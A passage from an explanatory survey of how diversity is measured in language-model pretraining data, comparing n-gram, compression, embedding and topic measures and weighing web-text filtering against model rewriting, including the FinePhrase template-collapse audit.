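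Cleaning a corpus can raise or lower a pooled ratio, depending on which kind of noise the corpus contains. Correcting random errors lowers the ratio, while removing repeated noise raises it. For example, the largest cluster of near-duplicate passages in *Institutional Books* was a notice about library fines, with 21,056 copies, and removing it would raise the ratio.

A low score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault either. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared human and model-written corpora with *Lessness*, an experimental prose work by Samuel Beckett. Beckett's text had the lowest ratios, and more than half of its 4-grams occur more than once. The choice of n can also hide differences. In the same comparison, the frequency curves of human and model text looked very similar for single words but separated clearly for runs of three and four.

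### New wording without new content

Rewriting can also produce the opposite fault, in which the wording varies but the content doesn't. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote short passages many times to teach a model the facts in them, a task they call knowledge injection. One five-sentence passage is about Sunnyside, a neighborhood in Fresno, California. It covers the neighborhood's boundary and main roads, its status as a "county island" largely outside the city, its growth from the 1950s through the 1970s, recent building, and a golf course designed by William P. Bell.

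The team used seven prompts to rewrite this five-sentence passage as a list of key concepts, a mind map, a list of implications, a set of questions and answers, a case study, a conversation between two readers and a lesson by a teacher. Because the seven texts differ greatly in form, together they contain many more different n-grams than seven copies of the passage would. Yet nearly all their reliable information is in the original. Some of the added variety comes from guesses and mistakes. The key-concepts version adds that Fresno is the fifth-largest city in the state, which isn't in the passage, and turns the two main roads into boundaries of the neighborhood. Each of these changes raises the n-gram count.

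Restating facts can still be useful. After training on up to 3,200 rewrites of each of 200 Wikipedia passages, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 91.3 percent of questions about the passages without access to the text, up from 31.3 percent before that training. But the goal there was to memorize those passages. A developer who wants a pretraining corpus to teach broad knowledge would learn little about its coverage from the variety of wording in such rewrites.

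Within-document scores don't measure how much documents resemble each other. The two systems from He and colleagues that had equal entropy but different pooled ratios are part of a larger comparison, which also reports Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU measures how much of each document's wording recurs in the others, so a higher score means more resemblance. Entropy here covers single tokens, and distinct-4 is the pooled ratio for runs of four tokens.

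| Source of the text | Entropy per document (nats) | Distinct-4 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (web text) | 5.41 | 0.905 | 0.148 |
| MDLM | 4.90 | 0.859 | 0.195 |
| BD3-LM | 5.04 | 0.898 | 0.207 |
| GPT-2 small | 5.12 | 0.810 | 0.270 |
| ELF-B | 5.16 | 0.801 | 0.292 |
| He and colleagues' model, no repeated 4-grams within a document | 5.16 | 0.750 | 0.404 |

Ranking the five generators by within-document entropy almost reverses their ranking by variety across documents. MDLM and BD3-LM have the lowest entropy per document, but their documents resemble one another the least. They also write shorter documents, which lowers their entropy and slightly raises their distinct-4. Length can't explain the last two rows, though, which have equal entropy but clearly differ in the other two columns. The generators are small models that write without a source document, so the table can't show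 how similar rewrites are.

Model text can even be less repetitive than its source text when repetition is measured within each document. In *REER-PT* (2026), a model wrote annotations to go alongside pretraining documents. On average, 0.203 percent of the 13-grams in an annotation repeated an earlier one in the same text, compared with 0.615 percent in the source documents. Every annotation could still follow the same template, because this measure doesn't compare annotations with each other.

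### What other measures add

Compression ratio measures repetition without requiring a choice of n. A program such as gzip replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. Riaz and colleagues report a ratio of 3.67 for financial texts that a model wrote from a template prompt and 2.74 for web pages on finance. Compressing a sequence of grammatical labels (noun, verb and so on) instead of the words can reveal sentence templates even when the nouns change each time.

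Papers calculate the compression ratio in opposite ways. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original size, so a higher ratio means more varied text. Its machine text scored 0.587 and its human text 0.541, which would make the machine text more varied, although it was more predictable to the language model GPT-2. Tang and colleagues define a lower ratio as less diverse but label it as more diverse in their results. The label must be correct, because their values run from about 3 to 19, which is possible only if the original size is divided by the compressed size. Gzip also detects repetition only within 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, so it misses repetition farther apart and the score depends on the order of the documents.

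**Self-BLEU** is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short n-grams also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the collection as references and averages the scores. It directly measures resemblance between texts, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the collection's size. He and colleagues used only 300 documents from each source. Scores from different setups also can't be compared. The human web pages in the table score 0.148, while Tang and colleagues report 0.001 for rewrites of a single passage. Comparing these scores would imply that the rewrites are far more varied than unrelated web pages.

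Fitting Heaps' law gives an exponent, β, that describes how fast vocabulary grows with corpus size, which makes corpora of different sizes easier to compare. *Neurograf v1* (2026) fitted a separate exponent for each source of its Romanian training data, even though the sources ranged from 0.031 to 50.7 percent of the words. The method compares the vocabularies of text blocks of different lengths, so it fails if a pipeline has already cut the text into equal pieces. The report does not compare its exponent with English ones, because that would require the same text-extraction software and the same range of lengths. The method is also vulnerable to noise, such as the invented terms in the GPT-Neo study.

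**Sliding windows.** Another way to reduce the effect of length is to compute the single-word ratio inside a window of fixed size, move the window along the text, and average the results. *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) reports such a score, and it was still highest for Twitter posts, the shortest natural texts in the paper's collection. Repeats of a word that are farther apart than the window don't affect the score.

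The **Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, is computed from a table of similarities between every pair of texts. Dividing the table by the number of texts and computing its eigenvalues gives numbers that sum to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy in nats, and can be read as an effective number of different texts. For example, four texts score 2 if they form two pairs of identical texts and the pairs have nothing in common with each other. The result depends on the similarity measure used, and the size of the table grows with the square of the number of texts.

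In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) use such a score to choose new examples by calculating how much each candidate would raise the score of the existing set. This was feasible for about 2,000 examples, but each addition takes more computation as the set grows, so they suggest using a subsample for larger sets. Because the metrics' scales aren't comparable, they rank the candidates under each metric and combine the ranks instead of averaging the scores.

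Riaz and colleagues convert each text to an embedding, then measure the average distance between texts and the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbor. The second measure is more sensitive to near-copies. On the financial texts, web pages scored 55 percent higher than template-prompted text on the first measure and 163 percent higher on the second. Nearest neighbors get closer as a sample grows, so equal sample sizes matter here too.

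Embeddings can miss differences in wording. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, human text scored 0.971 for semantic diversity and synthetic text scored 0.951, despite the large gap in vocabulary growth. Embeddings can also miss a narrow choice of topics. Riaz and colleagues found that their method, which had improved most diversity scores, repeatedly generated the topics "ESG", "DeFi" and cryptocurrency.

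Topic entropy applies the entropy formula to the share of documents that a classifier assigns to each topic, instead of to n-grams. *CuraWeb* does this with a coarse and a fine set of labels. The score is easy to interpret, but it depends on the labels, and a million identically worded articles spread evenly across topics would get the maximum score. A lower score can also be intended. *CuraWeb* accepted a drop of about 0.13 bits, mostly in its final sampling step, to include more high-value documents, and the models trained on the result did better.

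Several measures are more informative than one, but they may disagree. Web pages on finance scored as more varied than any of the synthetic financial texts on six of the seven measures Riaz and colleagues used. They came last on the seventh, which measures how rare a text's words are in a reference corpus. Texts full of technical terms can score well on rarity even if they keep repeating the same terms.

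### Cutting every text to the same length

Tang and colleagues kept length from affecting their comparison by scoring every method on 10,500 words per source. For each of five source passages or articles per benchmark, they collected 105 rewrites from each method, excluding any under 100 words and cutting the rest to exactly 100. For their own method, the 105 rewrites were 15 from each of the seven prompts. They computed each metric over the 105 texts and averaged the results over the five sources.

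This makes the scores comparable, but it leaves out some text. The procedure would have excluded the sample mind map of Sunnyside, which has only about 80 words, and cut the last two paragraphs of the sample teacher's lesson, which repeat the main facts. Because it scores each source separately, it also can't detect whether rewrites of different passages resemble one another.

More diverse rewrites also didn't always produce a better model. In the test on questions about long articles, a competing method called Active Reading produced more diverse rewrites than the team's method on three of the four metrics and tied on the fourth. But the model trained on Active Reading's rewrites answered 51.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 57.0 percent for the model trained on the team's.

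### Checklist for a reported diversity number

- **Amount of text.** Look for samples with equal numbers of tokens, and for a second comparison with equal numbers of documents. If the sizes differ, expect the smaller sample to have a higher ratio and a lower entropy.
- **Level.** Find out whether the authors scored each document, the rewrites of one source, or the pooled corpus.
- **Definition.** Check the size of n, whether the units are words or tokens, and whether a higher value means more or less variety.
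- **Noise.** Check that all the texts went through the same cleaning, then read a few dozen random documents.
- **Content.** Look for a measure of topics or meaning beside the n-gram score, and for a check of the facts.
- **Size of the gap.** Compare it with the difference between two random halves of the same corpus.

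## Which loses more diversity, filtering web text or rewriting it?

On the evidence so far, rewritten text has less varied wording than the same amount of filtered web text, but filtering probably discards more of the variety in the original pool of pages. Filtering deletes whole pages, so it removes n-grams from the pool and adds none. Rewriting keeps something of every page but restates it in one model's style.

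A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of a pool of 1,243-token web pages, and a rewriter restates every page in 708 tokens. These are the average lengths in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. If the number of distinct words grows with the 0.6 power of text length, the filtered pages contain about 25 percent of the pool's distinct words. The rewrites would contain 71 percent if they were as varied as web text of the same length. To lose as much as the filter, the rewriter would have to use about 65 percent fewer distinct words than people do in the same amount of text. The largest published gap, described below, is about a third. But the calculation counts spam and typos as variety, and a filter is supposed to delete those.

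No paper published by early December 2026 appears to report both the unique n-gram ratio and the n-gram entropy of rewritten documents beside their originals. The published comparisons count distinct words or n-grams, or measure how much texts overlap. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports the ratio of distinct 4-grams, but it compares methods of generating text with each other, not with the source documents. *No Model Required* (2026) reports a distinct-3 ratio and an entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable each word is given the words before it, but its texts are the output of a model after six rounds of fine-tuning, not rewrites.

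The studies also compare different pairs of texts. *CuraWeb* compares unfiltered with filtered web text, Kang and colleagues compare unfiltered with rewritten text, and Nguyen and colleagues compare filtered with rewritten text.

### How filtering changes the mix of topics

The Chinese company Meituan built CuraWeb, a filtered English corpus of 2 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Its developers compared 50 million CuraWeb documents with equal samples of Common Crawl and four public corpora. The four are DCLM, Nemotron-CC, FineWeb-Edu (Hugging Face's collection of pages that a classifier rates as educational) and Dolma3 (the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models). A small model assigned every document one of 26 broad topics and one of 105 narrower ones. The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each filtered corpus and averaged its scores on ten tests.

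| Corpus | Entropy, 26 topics (bits) | Entropy, 105 topics (bits) | Distinct n-grams (millions) | All n-grams (billions) | Ratio | Average test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.442 | 5.917 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.380 | 6.148 | 4.10 | 11.7 | 0.000352 | 45.73 |
| DCLM | 4.308 | 6.122 | 4.68 | 15.6 | 0.000301 | 46.25 |
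| CuraWeb | 4.295 | 6.075 | 5.13 | 14.6 | 0.000352 | 48.07 |
| Dolma3 | 4.086 | 6.034 | 5.67 | 17.5 | 0.000324 | 45.30 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.733 | 5.477 | 3.18 | 14.9 | 0.000213 | 44.26 |

Common Crawl's entropy over the broad topics corresponds to about 22 equally common topics. DCLM, which keeps the top tenth of pages by a general quality score, still has the equivalent of 20. FineWeb-Edu has the equivalent of 13, because science and health make up 37 percent of its documents. So a strict filter can preserve most of the topic diversity, and the selection criterion matters more than the amount of text removed.

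The ranking changes when diversity is measured over narrower topics. Unfiltered Common Crawl is as diverse as a corpus with 60 equally common topics, DCLM is as diverse as one with 70, and every filtered corpus except FineWeb-Edu is more diverse than Common Crawl. Presumably a few kinds of page dominate the raw web, and removing many of them makes the mix more even. CuraWeb's quality filter, for example, removed pages labeled as adult content, online communities and games at much higher rates than average.

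CuraWeb's pipeline also shows which steps reduce variety. After the rule-based filter, the topic entropy of the documents was 4.419 bits. A quality filter and two rounds of deduplication then removed 81 percent of the remaining documents, but entropy barely changed, at 4.417. It fell to 4.330 when the team dropped documents with little educational, practical or factual value. A final weighted sampling step lowered it slightly more, to 4.295, even though 40 percent of each document's sampling score depends on how far it lies from other documents in an embedding space. The other 60 percent depends on its value.

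The rules can do more damage. A widely used set would have kept only 32.6 percent of the documents, compared with 87.3 percent for the team's relaxed version. One standard rule deletes pages if fewer than 80 percent of their characters are letters, which removes spam but also pages full of formulas. The team lowered that threshold to 26 percent and exempted mathematics, science and code pages from all the rules.

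### How filtering changes the wording

*CuraWeb* probably counts single words as its n-grams, and it counts puzzlingly few. Its DCLM sample contains about 311 n-grams per document, while DCLM documents average over 1,200 tokens elsewhere, so *CuraWeb* may count only part of each document.

Sample size barely affects one comparison in the table, between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, because the two samples contain almost the same amount of text. FineWeb-Edu has 32 percent fewer distinct n-grams, so its filter narrowed the vocabulary as well as the topics.

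The count and the ratio disagree for Nemotron-CC and DCLM. Nemotron-CC has fewer distinct n-grams but a higher ratio, because its sample contains 25 percent less text. If the number of distinct n-grams again grows as the 0.6 power of text size, DCLM would have about 3.9 million at Nemotron-CC's size, close to Nemotron-CC's 4.1 million. The two corpora are therefore probably about equally varied in wording.

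The same problem appears within CuraWeb's own pipeline, where the team took 50 million documents after each step:

| After this step | All n-grams (billions) | Distinct n-grams (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 12.5 | 4.68 | 0.000373 |
| Quality filter | 9.9 | 4.66 | 0.000471 |
| Removing documents with similar wording | 9.1 | 4.89 | 0.000535 |
| Removing documents with similar meaning | 8.5 | 4.73 | 0.000560 |
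| Value filter | 12.9 | 4.82 | 0.000374 |
| Final sampling | 14.6 | 5.13 | 0.000352 |

From the end of deduplication to the final corpus, the ratio of distinct to total n-grams fell by 37 percent, while the number of distinct n-grams rose by 8 percent. The value filter and the sampling favored longer documents, so the same number of documents contained 72 percent more text, and the ratio falls as text gets longer.

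Size may not explain the whole drop. If vocabulary grows as text length raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.6, 72 percent more text should bring 24 to 39 percent more distinct words, but the increase was 8 percent. Vocabulary grows more slowly in samples of billions of words, so the expected increase is uncertain, but selecting for value probably made the wording somewhat more uniform. Deduplication, which removed documents with similar wording, had the opposite effect. It left the sample with 8 percent less text but 5 percent more distinct n-grams.

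These two effects roughly cancel. The sample taken after the value filter has 3 percent more distinct n-grams than the sample taken after the rules, and the two contain almost the same amount of text. CuraWeb's pipeline therefore deleted most of its documents without making the wording of an average sample measurably more uniform.

The paper describes CuraWeb's 5.13 million distinct n-grams as the highest count among the corpora compared, but its table lists 5.67 million for Dolma3. The Dolma3 sample contains 20 percent more text than CuraWeb's, which could account for the whole difference. Test scores don't closely follow the n-gram counts. Dolma3 has the most distinct n-grams but the second-lowest average score, and FineWeb-Edu has the fewest n-grams and the lowest score, despite having the best rating for document quality.

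A large part of the dataset released with Nemotron-CC is rewritten text, but the paper doesn't specify whether its sample included any, so it's unclear whether these results reflect rewriting. The sample's documents are about a quarter shorter than DCLM's. Rewrites could explain that, but so could NVIDIA's looser filters, which may have let in more short original pages.

Filters can also select for variety directly. In the fine-tuning experiments in *No Model Required*, training only on the documents with the highest entropy rate left the model's output at 1.43 bits per word after six rounds, compared with 0.79 without a filter. Choosing the documents that gzip compressed least raised the distinct-3 ratio by 17 percent. Choosing the documents with the fewest repeated 4-grams made no measurable difference.

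### Rewrites compared with filtered pages

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to comparing filtering and rewriting directly. They counted distinct bigrams in high-scoring web pages, in their own rewrites and in three kinds of text that NVIDIA generated for Nemotron-CC: Wikipedia-style rephrasings, summaries of the knowledge in a page, and question-and-answer pairs. They compared equal numbers of documents and, separately, equal numbers of tokens. The paper plots the results but doesn't list the counts.

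Web pages had the most distinct bigrams in both comparisons. With equal numbers of documents, the team's rewrites and NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style rephrasings came next, at similar levels, followed by the other two NVIDIA datasets. With equal numbers of tokens, the team's rewrites were a close second, slightly ahead of all three NVIDIA datasets.

Length explains part of the first result. On average, the web pages were about twice as long as the team's rewrites, but the medians were much closer, at 764 tokens for the pages and 695 for the rewrites. A few very long pages cause the gap in the averages. The longest web page in the sample had 178,000 tokens, while the longest rewrite had 6,688.

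Comparing samples with equal token counts favors short texts, because a sample of short texts covers more source pages. The question-and-answer sample covered about 22 times as many source pages as the web sample but contained fewer distinct bigrams, which is good evidence that the format or the model made the wording more uniform.

The web pages in this test were the top-scoring 10 percent of the pool, and the team's rewrites had been filtered too. The test shows that filtered pages are more varied than filtered rewrites, but it can't show how much variety the filter removed, because the team didn't count bigrams in the unfiltered pool. The two sets also come mostly from different pages, with only about 18 percent of the documents in both, so the test doesn't compare pages with their own rewrites.

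Some of the difference must also be noise that a rewriter corrects or leaves out. One of the team's examples is a web page about surgery that contains the stray Serbian phrase "holter ekg cena beograd". The phrase adds several rare bigrams, and the rewrite correctly drops it.

Rewriting changes content less than wording. Nguyen and colleagues compared embeddings of 1,000 pages and their rewrites and found most pairs similar in meaning. The Wikipedia-style rephrasings stayed even closer to their sources. The freer rewrites differed most from their sources when the pages had little or jumbled information, because the model then had to make up more of the text. In a plot of the embeddings, the rewrites and the filtered pages formed fairly distinct groups, which the team takes as a sign that combining them covers a wider range of text than either alone.

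### Rewrites compared with unfiltered pages

Kang and colleagues compared their rewrites and generated textbooks with unfiltered Common Crawl, the source of the pages they had rewritten. They plotted how often each single token occurred, using a tokenizer with about 128,000 entries. Common Crawl covered a wider range of tokens than any of the synthetic datasets, and its tokens were spread slightly more evenly. They describe the loss from synthetic text as slight and don't quantify it.

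Single tokens are a weak test of whether rewriting reduces diversity, because the vocabulary is fixed and almost any large sample of English uses most of the common entries. A model could begin every rewritten document with the same sentence and hardly change which tokens occur. So the small difference in single tokens could accompany a much larger one in bigrams or longer sequences.

Some of the lost diversity may also be foreign-language text. One of the two kinds of rewrite used a prompt for "high quality English", so scraps of other languages would tend to disappear. The Danish word "hvor" and the Turkish word "dön" are among the tokens that were frequent in the team's test data but rare or missing in some of the training sets.

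The team also measured how closely each training set's token frequencies matched those of the test data, which consisted of 14 kinds of text from a public collection called The Pile and a set of Wikipedia articles. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log₂ (p / q)

Here p is a token's share of the test text, q is its share of the training text, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. A token that makes up 1 percent of the test text adds 0.01 bits if it is half as common in the training text, and about 0.07 bits if it is a hundred times rarer there. Tokens that are common in the test text but nearly absent from the training text therefore raise the divergence most.

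Unfiltered Common Crawl had the lowest divergence, so its token frequencies were closest to the test data. Divergence measures similarity rather than diversity, since a varied corpus could still differ greatly from a particular test set. It also didn't predict which model would do best, as models trained on mixtures of web and synthetic text had a lower test loss than models trained on Common Crawl alone.

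Rewriting can add formatting that web pages lose when software extracts their text, even as it reduces the variety of words. Common Crawl rarely contained the token for a period followed by a blank line, which marks the end of a paragraph, and the model trained on it had a high loss wherever that token appeared. The question-and-answer rewrites made colons much more common.

### How fast the vocabulary grows

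*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, a paper on fine-tuning data, gives the clearest numbers for a gap between human and model wording. It compares human answers to about 13,500 questions with 12 models' answers to the same questions, and fits Heaps' law to each set. The exponent β was 0.618 for the human answers and between 0.531 and 0.576 for the models' answers.

The other constant, K, was lower for people, at 12.5, than for any of the models, at 16 to 28, so the fitted curves cross. The curve for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gives a slightly larger vocabulary than the human curve in samples below about 2,800 tokens. At a million tokens, it gives about 43,100 distinct words, about a third fewer than the 63,700 for people. Comparing a few pages of text could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing a corpus.

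These models were answering questions, whereas a rewriter takes most of its names, numbers and technical terms from the source page, and those make up much of a corpus's rare vocabulary. So the gap for rewritten web text is probably smaller than a third, though nobody seems to have fitted the same curves to web pages and their rewrites.

### Rewriting that changes as little as possible

Rewriting doesn't necessarily make text more uniform. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used a model to remove private information or offensive language from data while changing as little else as possible. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote each of 100,000 pairs of messages from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, to remove the toxic content. For comparison, the same model wrote 100,000 short conversations from scratch.

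The team measured diversity on 10,000 examples from each set with ROUGE-2, which scores the share of bigrams two texts have in common from 0 to 1, so higher scores mean less variety. Pairs of texts averaged 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the conversations written from scratch. The rewrites were about as varied as the originals, and the generated conversations overlapped more than three times as much.

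Jiang and colleagues report that the rewritten messages were slightly more diverse than the originals. But the rewrites had very slightly higher bigram overlap, so the claim must rest on the team's other measure, the average distance between text embeddings. Both differences are probably too small to matter.

An average over pairs can also miss a template that only a small fraction of texts share. Suppose one text in ten follows a template and shares six of its ten bigrams with every other text that follows it. Both texts follow the template in 1 percent of pairs, which adds 0.006 to the average and more than doubles it. If only one text in a hundred follows the template, the average rises by 0.00006, which is too little to notice.

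Forum messages are also easier to preserve than web pages because they are short and the rewriter only had to change the offensive parts. A prompt that turns every page into an encyclopedia article changes the form of the whole text, so the result applies more to light editing than to the rewriting that most pretraining pipelines use. Still, the same model produced both the varied rewrites and the repetitive conversations, which suggests that the loss of variety comes from the instructions as well as from the model.

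### What a fair comparison would need

A direct test would apply both methods to the same pool of pages, after the same cleaning and deduplication. A million pages would probably be enough to compare these versions of the pool:

- all the pages as people wrote them
- a random tenth of the pages
- the top-scoring tenth, chosen by a quality classifier
- a rewrite of every page
- a rewrite of each page in the top-scoring tenth
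- every page with only its typos and leftover menu text corrected

The random tenth would show how much variety a pool loses just by shrinking, and the difference between it and the top-scoring tenth would show the effect of the classifier's preferences. Comparing the top-scoring pages with their own rewrites would isolate the rewriter's effect, which Nguyen and colleagues couldn't do because their two sets contained mostly different pages. The lightly corrected pages would show how much of the apparent loss from rewriting comes only from removing errors.

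Each version would need pooled counts of distinct n-grams and pooled n-gram entropy, for single words, bigrams and longer sequences. The counts should come from samples with equal numbers of tokens, and also from each whole version to show how much of the original pool survives. The same classifier should label the topics of every version at both a broad and a narrow level, because Common Crawl's rank in CuraWeb's table depends on the level.

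N-gram counts alone would still treat a lost fact and a lost typo alike. A more direct measure would be the share of distinct names, dates and numbers in the corrected pages that remains, calculated separately for the filtered pages and the rewrites. It would count only items that the source pages contain, so a rewriter couldn't improve its score by inventing names.

The test should also cover more than one prompt and more than one rewrite per page, since developers often use several. This would take a modest amount of computing time. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that their 70-billion-parameter rewriter needs about 88,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips to generate 100 billion tokens. At their average length of 719 tokens, rewriting a million pages once would take roughly 630 hours, and smaller rewriters would need less.

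## What makes a rewriter's output uniform, and what keeps it varied?

How uniform a rewritten corpus becomes depends on the sampling settings and the source pages as well as on the model and its instructions.

### How a rewriter comes to repeat itself

A rewriter is almost always a model that its developers tuned to follow instructions after pretraining it. Tuning tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a family of open models released in versions from before, during and after tuning. Each version had 7 billion parameters and answered each prompt 16 times. The average distance between the embeddings of the answers, taken over 15 tasks, fell from 0.32 before tuning to 0.12 in one finished version and 0.11 in another. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct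 answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 before tuning to 1.8 after it.

The loss depended on the tuning data. One version first learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models, and lost 62 percent of the original diversity. Another version started from that model and learned from a broader set of examples, which reduced the loss to 38 percent. Later tuning stages undid this improvement.

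Those figures describe variety of meaning. Variety of wording, which the team measured with a count of distinct n-grams, mostly held steady or rose. On a creative writing task it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of that rise may come from the sampling settings. The team ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, but the recommended setting for the untuned model is 1.0, and untuned models often repeat themselves at low temperatures. The experiment also compares answers to a single prompt, whereas the worry about rewritten data is that rewrites of different pages resemble each other. Tuning clearly narrows what a model will say in reply to one request, but it's less clear that it narrows the wording of a whole corpus.

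Sampling settings narrow the choice further. Suppose a rewriter could open an article in four ways, with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At 0.7, the setting Kang and colleagues used, the probabilities become about 59, 28, 11 and 2 percent. Their top-p of 0.95 then keeps the most likely openings until their combined probability reaches 95 percent, which takes three and excludes the fourth. Over a million pages, the fourth opening would go from about 50,000 uses to none, and the effective number of openings would drop from 3.1 to 2.5. The same narrowing happens at every later token.

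The prompt stays the same for every page. Some prompts dictate a stock opening, which the pipeline then has to delete. Others include a request for variety that the model can't meet. NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style prompt specifies a "diverse paraphrase", and Nguyen and colleagues' prompt includes an instruction not to "sound like the same expert for all tasks". But the model reads one page at a time and has no record of its other rewrites, so it can't avoid phrases it has already overused. Yu and Xiong (2025) observed in *RePro*, a paper on training better rewriters, that output from Nguyen and colleagues' prompt often contains phrases like "To understand the context of the".

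The source page helps keep rewrites varied, because a faithful rewrite has to reuse its names, numbers and technical terms. Repetition is therefore concentrated in the parts the page doesn't determine, such as the opening, headings, linking phrases and conclusion. Pages with little content leave more for the model to fill in, so they probably produce the most uniform rewrites.

### The FinePhrase audit

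Template collapse is the extreme case, in which a rewriter gives most of its outputs the same opening or structure. While building FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues had six models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters rewrite web pages using the math, FAQ, table and tutorial prompts. They mixed each set of rewrites half and half with original text and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens of the mixture. SmolLM2, from Hugging Face, where most of the team works, produced the best training data. Alibaba's Qwen 3 produced the worst, although it followed the instructions much more reliably. This puzzling result led the team to look for template collapse.

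The team first examined 1,000 outputs from each of these two models for the math prompt. All of Qwen 3's outputs had separate problem and solution sections, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution. But 115 of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening occurred three times. SmolLM2's outputs also varied more in length, from 4 to 4,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 2,600 for Qwen 3.

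A larger audit compared only the first ten characters of 10,000 math outputs from each of the six models. The last column of this table gives the average score of models trained on each rewriter's data, across 12 tests and all four prompts. Training on unrewritten DCLM text gave a score of 13.77.

| Rewriter | Distinct openings | Outputs with the commonest opening | Outputs with no digits (%) | Correct equations (%) | Average test score |
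|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 23.0 | 57.3 | 16.55 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 3,733 | 2.1 | 71.1 | 15.54 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 1.9 | 61.8 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 0.7 | 71.6 | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 7.7 | 68.1 | 14.72 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 7,619 | 0.1 | 78.9 | 14.49 |

Qwen 3 produced only 40 different openings, and 7,619 of its outputs began with the same one. SmolLM2's most common opening now covers almost a third of its outputs, so the two audits must have defined an opening differently.

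The audit covers only the first ten characters of each output. The sample Qwen 3 output in the paper starts with "Problem:" in Markdown bold, which takes up all ten characters, counting the two opening asterisks, before the math problem begins. Thousands of outputs carry the same label, but their problems may be about discs, recipes or train times. In a 300-token output, a label of three or four tokens is about 1 percent of the text, and a model in training would quickly learn to predict it. So the 7,619 figure is good evidence of a fixed format but only weak evidence that the rest of the text is repetitive.

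### Does variety explain the better data?

The top and bottom rows of the table fit Niklaus and colleagues' conclusion that diversity during pretraining matters more than strict adherence to a format, but the middle rows don't. Falcon 3 has the second-fewest openings and the second-best score. Gemma 3 has almost as many openings as SmolLM2 and the second-worst score. Across all six models, the rank correlation between distinct openings and test score is about 0.49, which could easily be chance with so few models. Without SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, it is −0.8. The openings also come from only the math prompt, while the scores average over four prompts.

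The team's other evidence is a correlation of −0.29 between the trained models' test scores and "rigid formatting consistency", which the team measures using Vendi scores. This correlation is weak, since its square of about 0.08 means that differences in consistency would account for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the ranking of the datasets. A correlation of this size needs about 80 datasets to reach the reported significance level (p < 0.01). Many of those datasets presumably share a prompt or a rewriter, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. The appendix with the audit doesn't explain which datasets the team included, or how it turned Vendi scores, which rise with variety, into a measure of consistency.

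A one-line entry on a link aggregator, backlist's *Synthetic Data Playbook*, is consistent with this. According to the entry, most diversity metrics did not predict data quality across 83 experiments with synthetic pretraining data, and only one, G-Vendi, stood out. The number of experiments fits the correlation above, but the entry is too brief to be strong evidence.

Niklaus and colleagues also offer a rival explanation for SmolLM2's advantage. Its tuning data included a set of rewriting tasks called Smol-Rewrite, so it had already been trained for the job. Its advantage is largest on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions from a passage, where models trained on its rewrites scored 59.7, against 51.6 for Falcon 3's. That gap alone accounts for two-thirds of SmolLM2's lead over Falcon 3 in the 12-test average. A general benefit from more varied text would probably have shown up more evenly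 across the tests. But SQuAD scores swing more than the others whenever the data changes, so the uneven lead doesn't settle the matter.

One sample suggests how SmolLM2's failed math problems could help on a reading test like SQuAD. Given a web page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, SmolLM2 responded to the math prompt with a question about who Williams was and a "solution" summarizing his career. The result is useless as a math problem but good practice for that kind of test. Still, SmolLM2's SQuAD scores were high for all four prompts, so failed math problems can't be the whole explanation.

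### How large the rewriter needs to be

A larger model might produce more varied rewrites, and so better training data, if it has a wider range of expression. Published comparisons differ on where the gains from size stop.

| Work | Rewriter | Result by number of parameters | Gains stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niklaus and colleagues, math prompt | Gemma 3 | 270M: 13.80; 1B: 15.31; 4B: 15.06; 12B: 14.68; 27B: 14.76 | about 1B |
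| Niklaus and colleagues, guided rewriting | Gemma 3 | 270M: 13.29; 1B: 13.73; 4B: 14.58; 12B: 14.33; 27B: 14.24 | about 4B |
| *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* | Llama 3 | 1B: 47.3; 3B: 48.8; 8B: 49.2 | about 3B |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 8B better than 3B; 70B equal or worse | about 8B |

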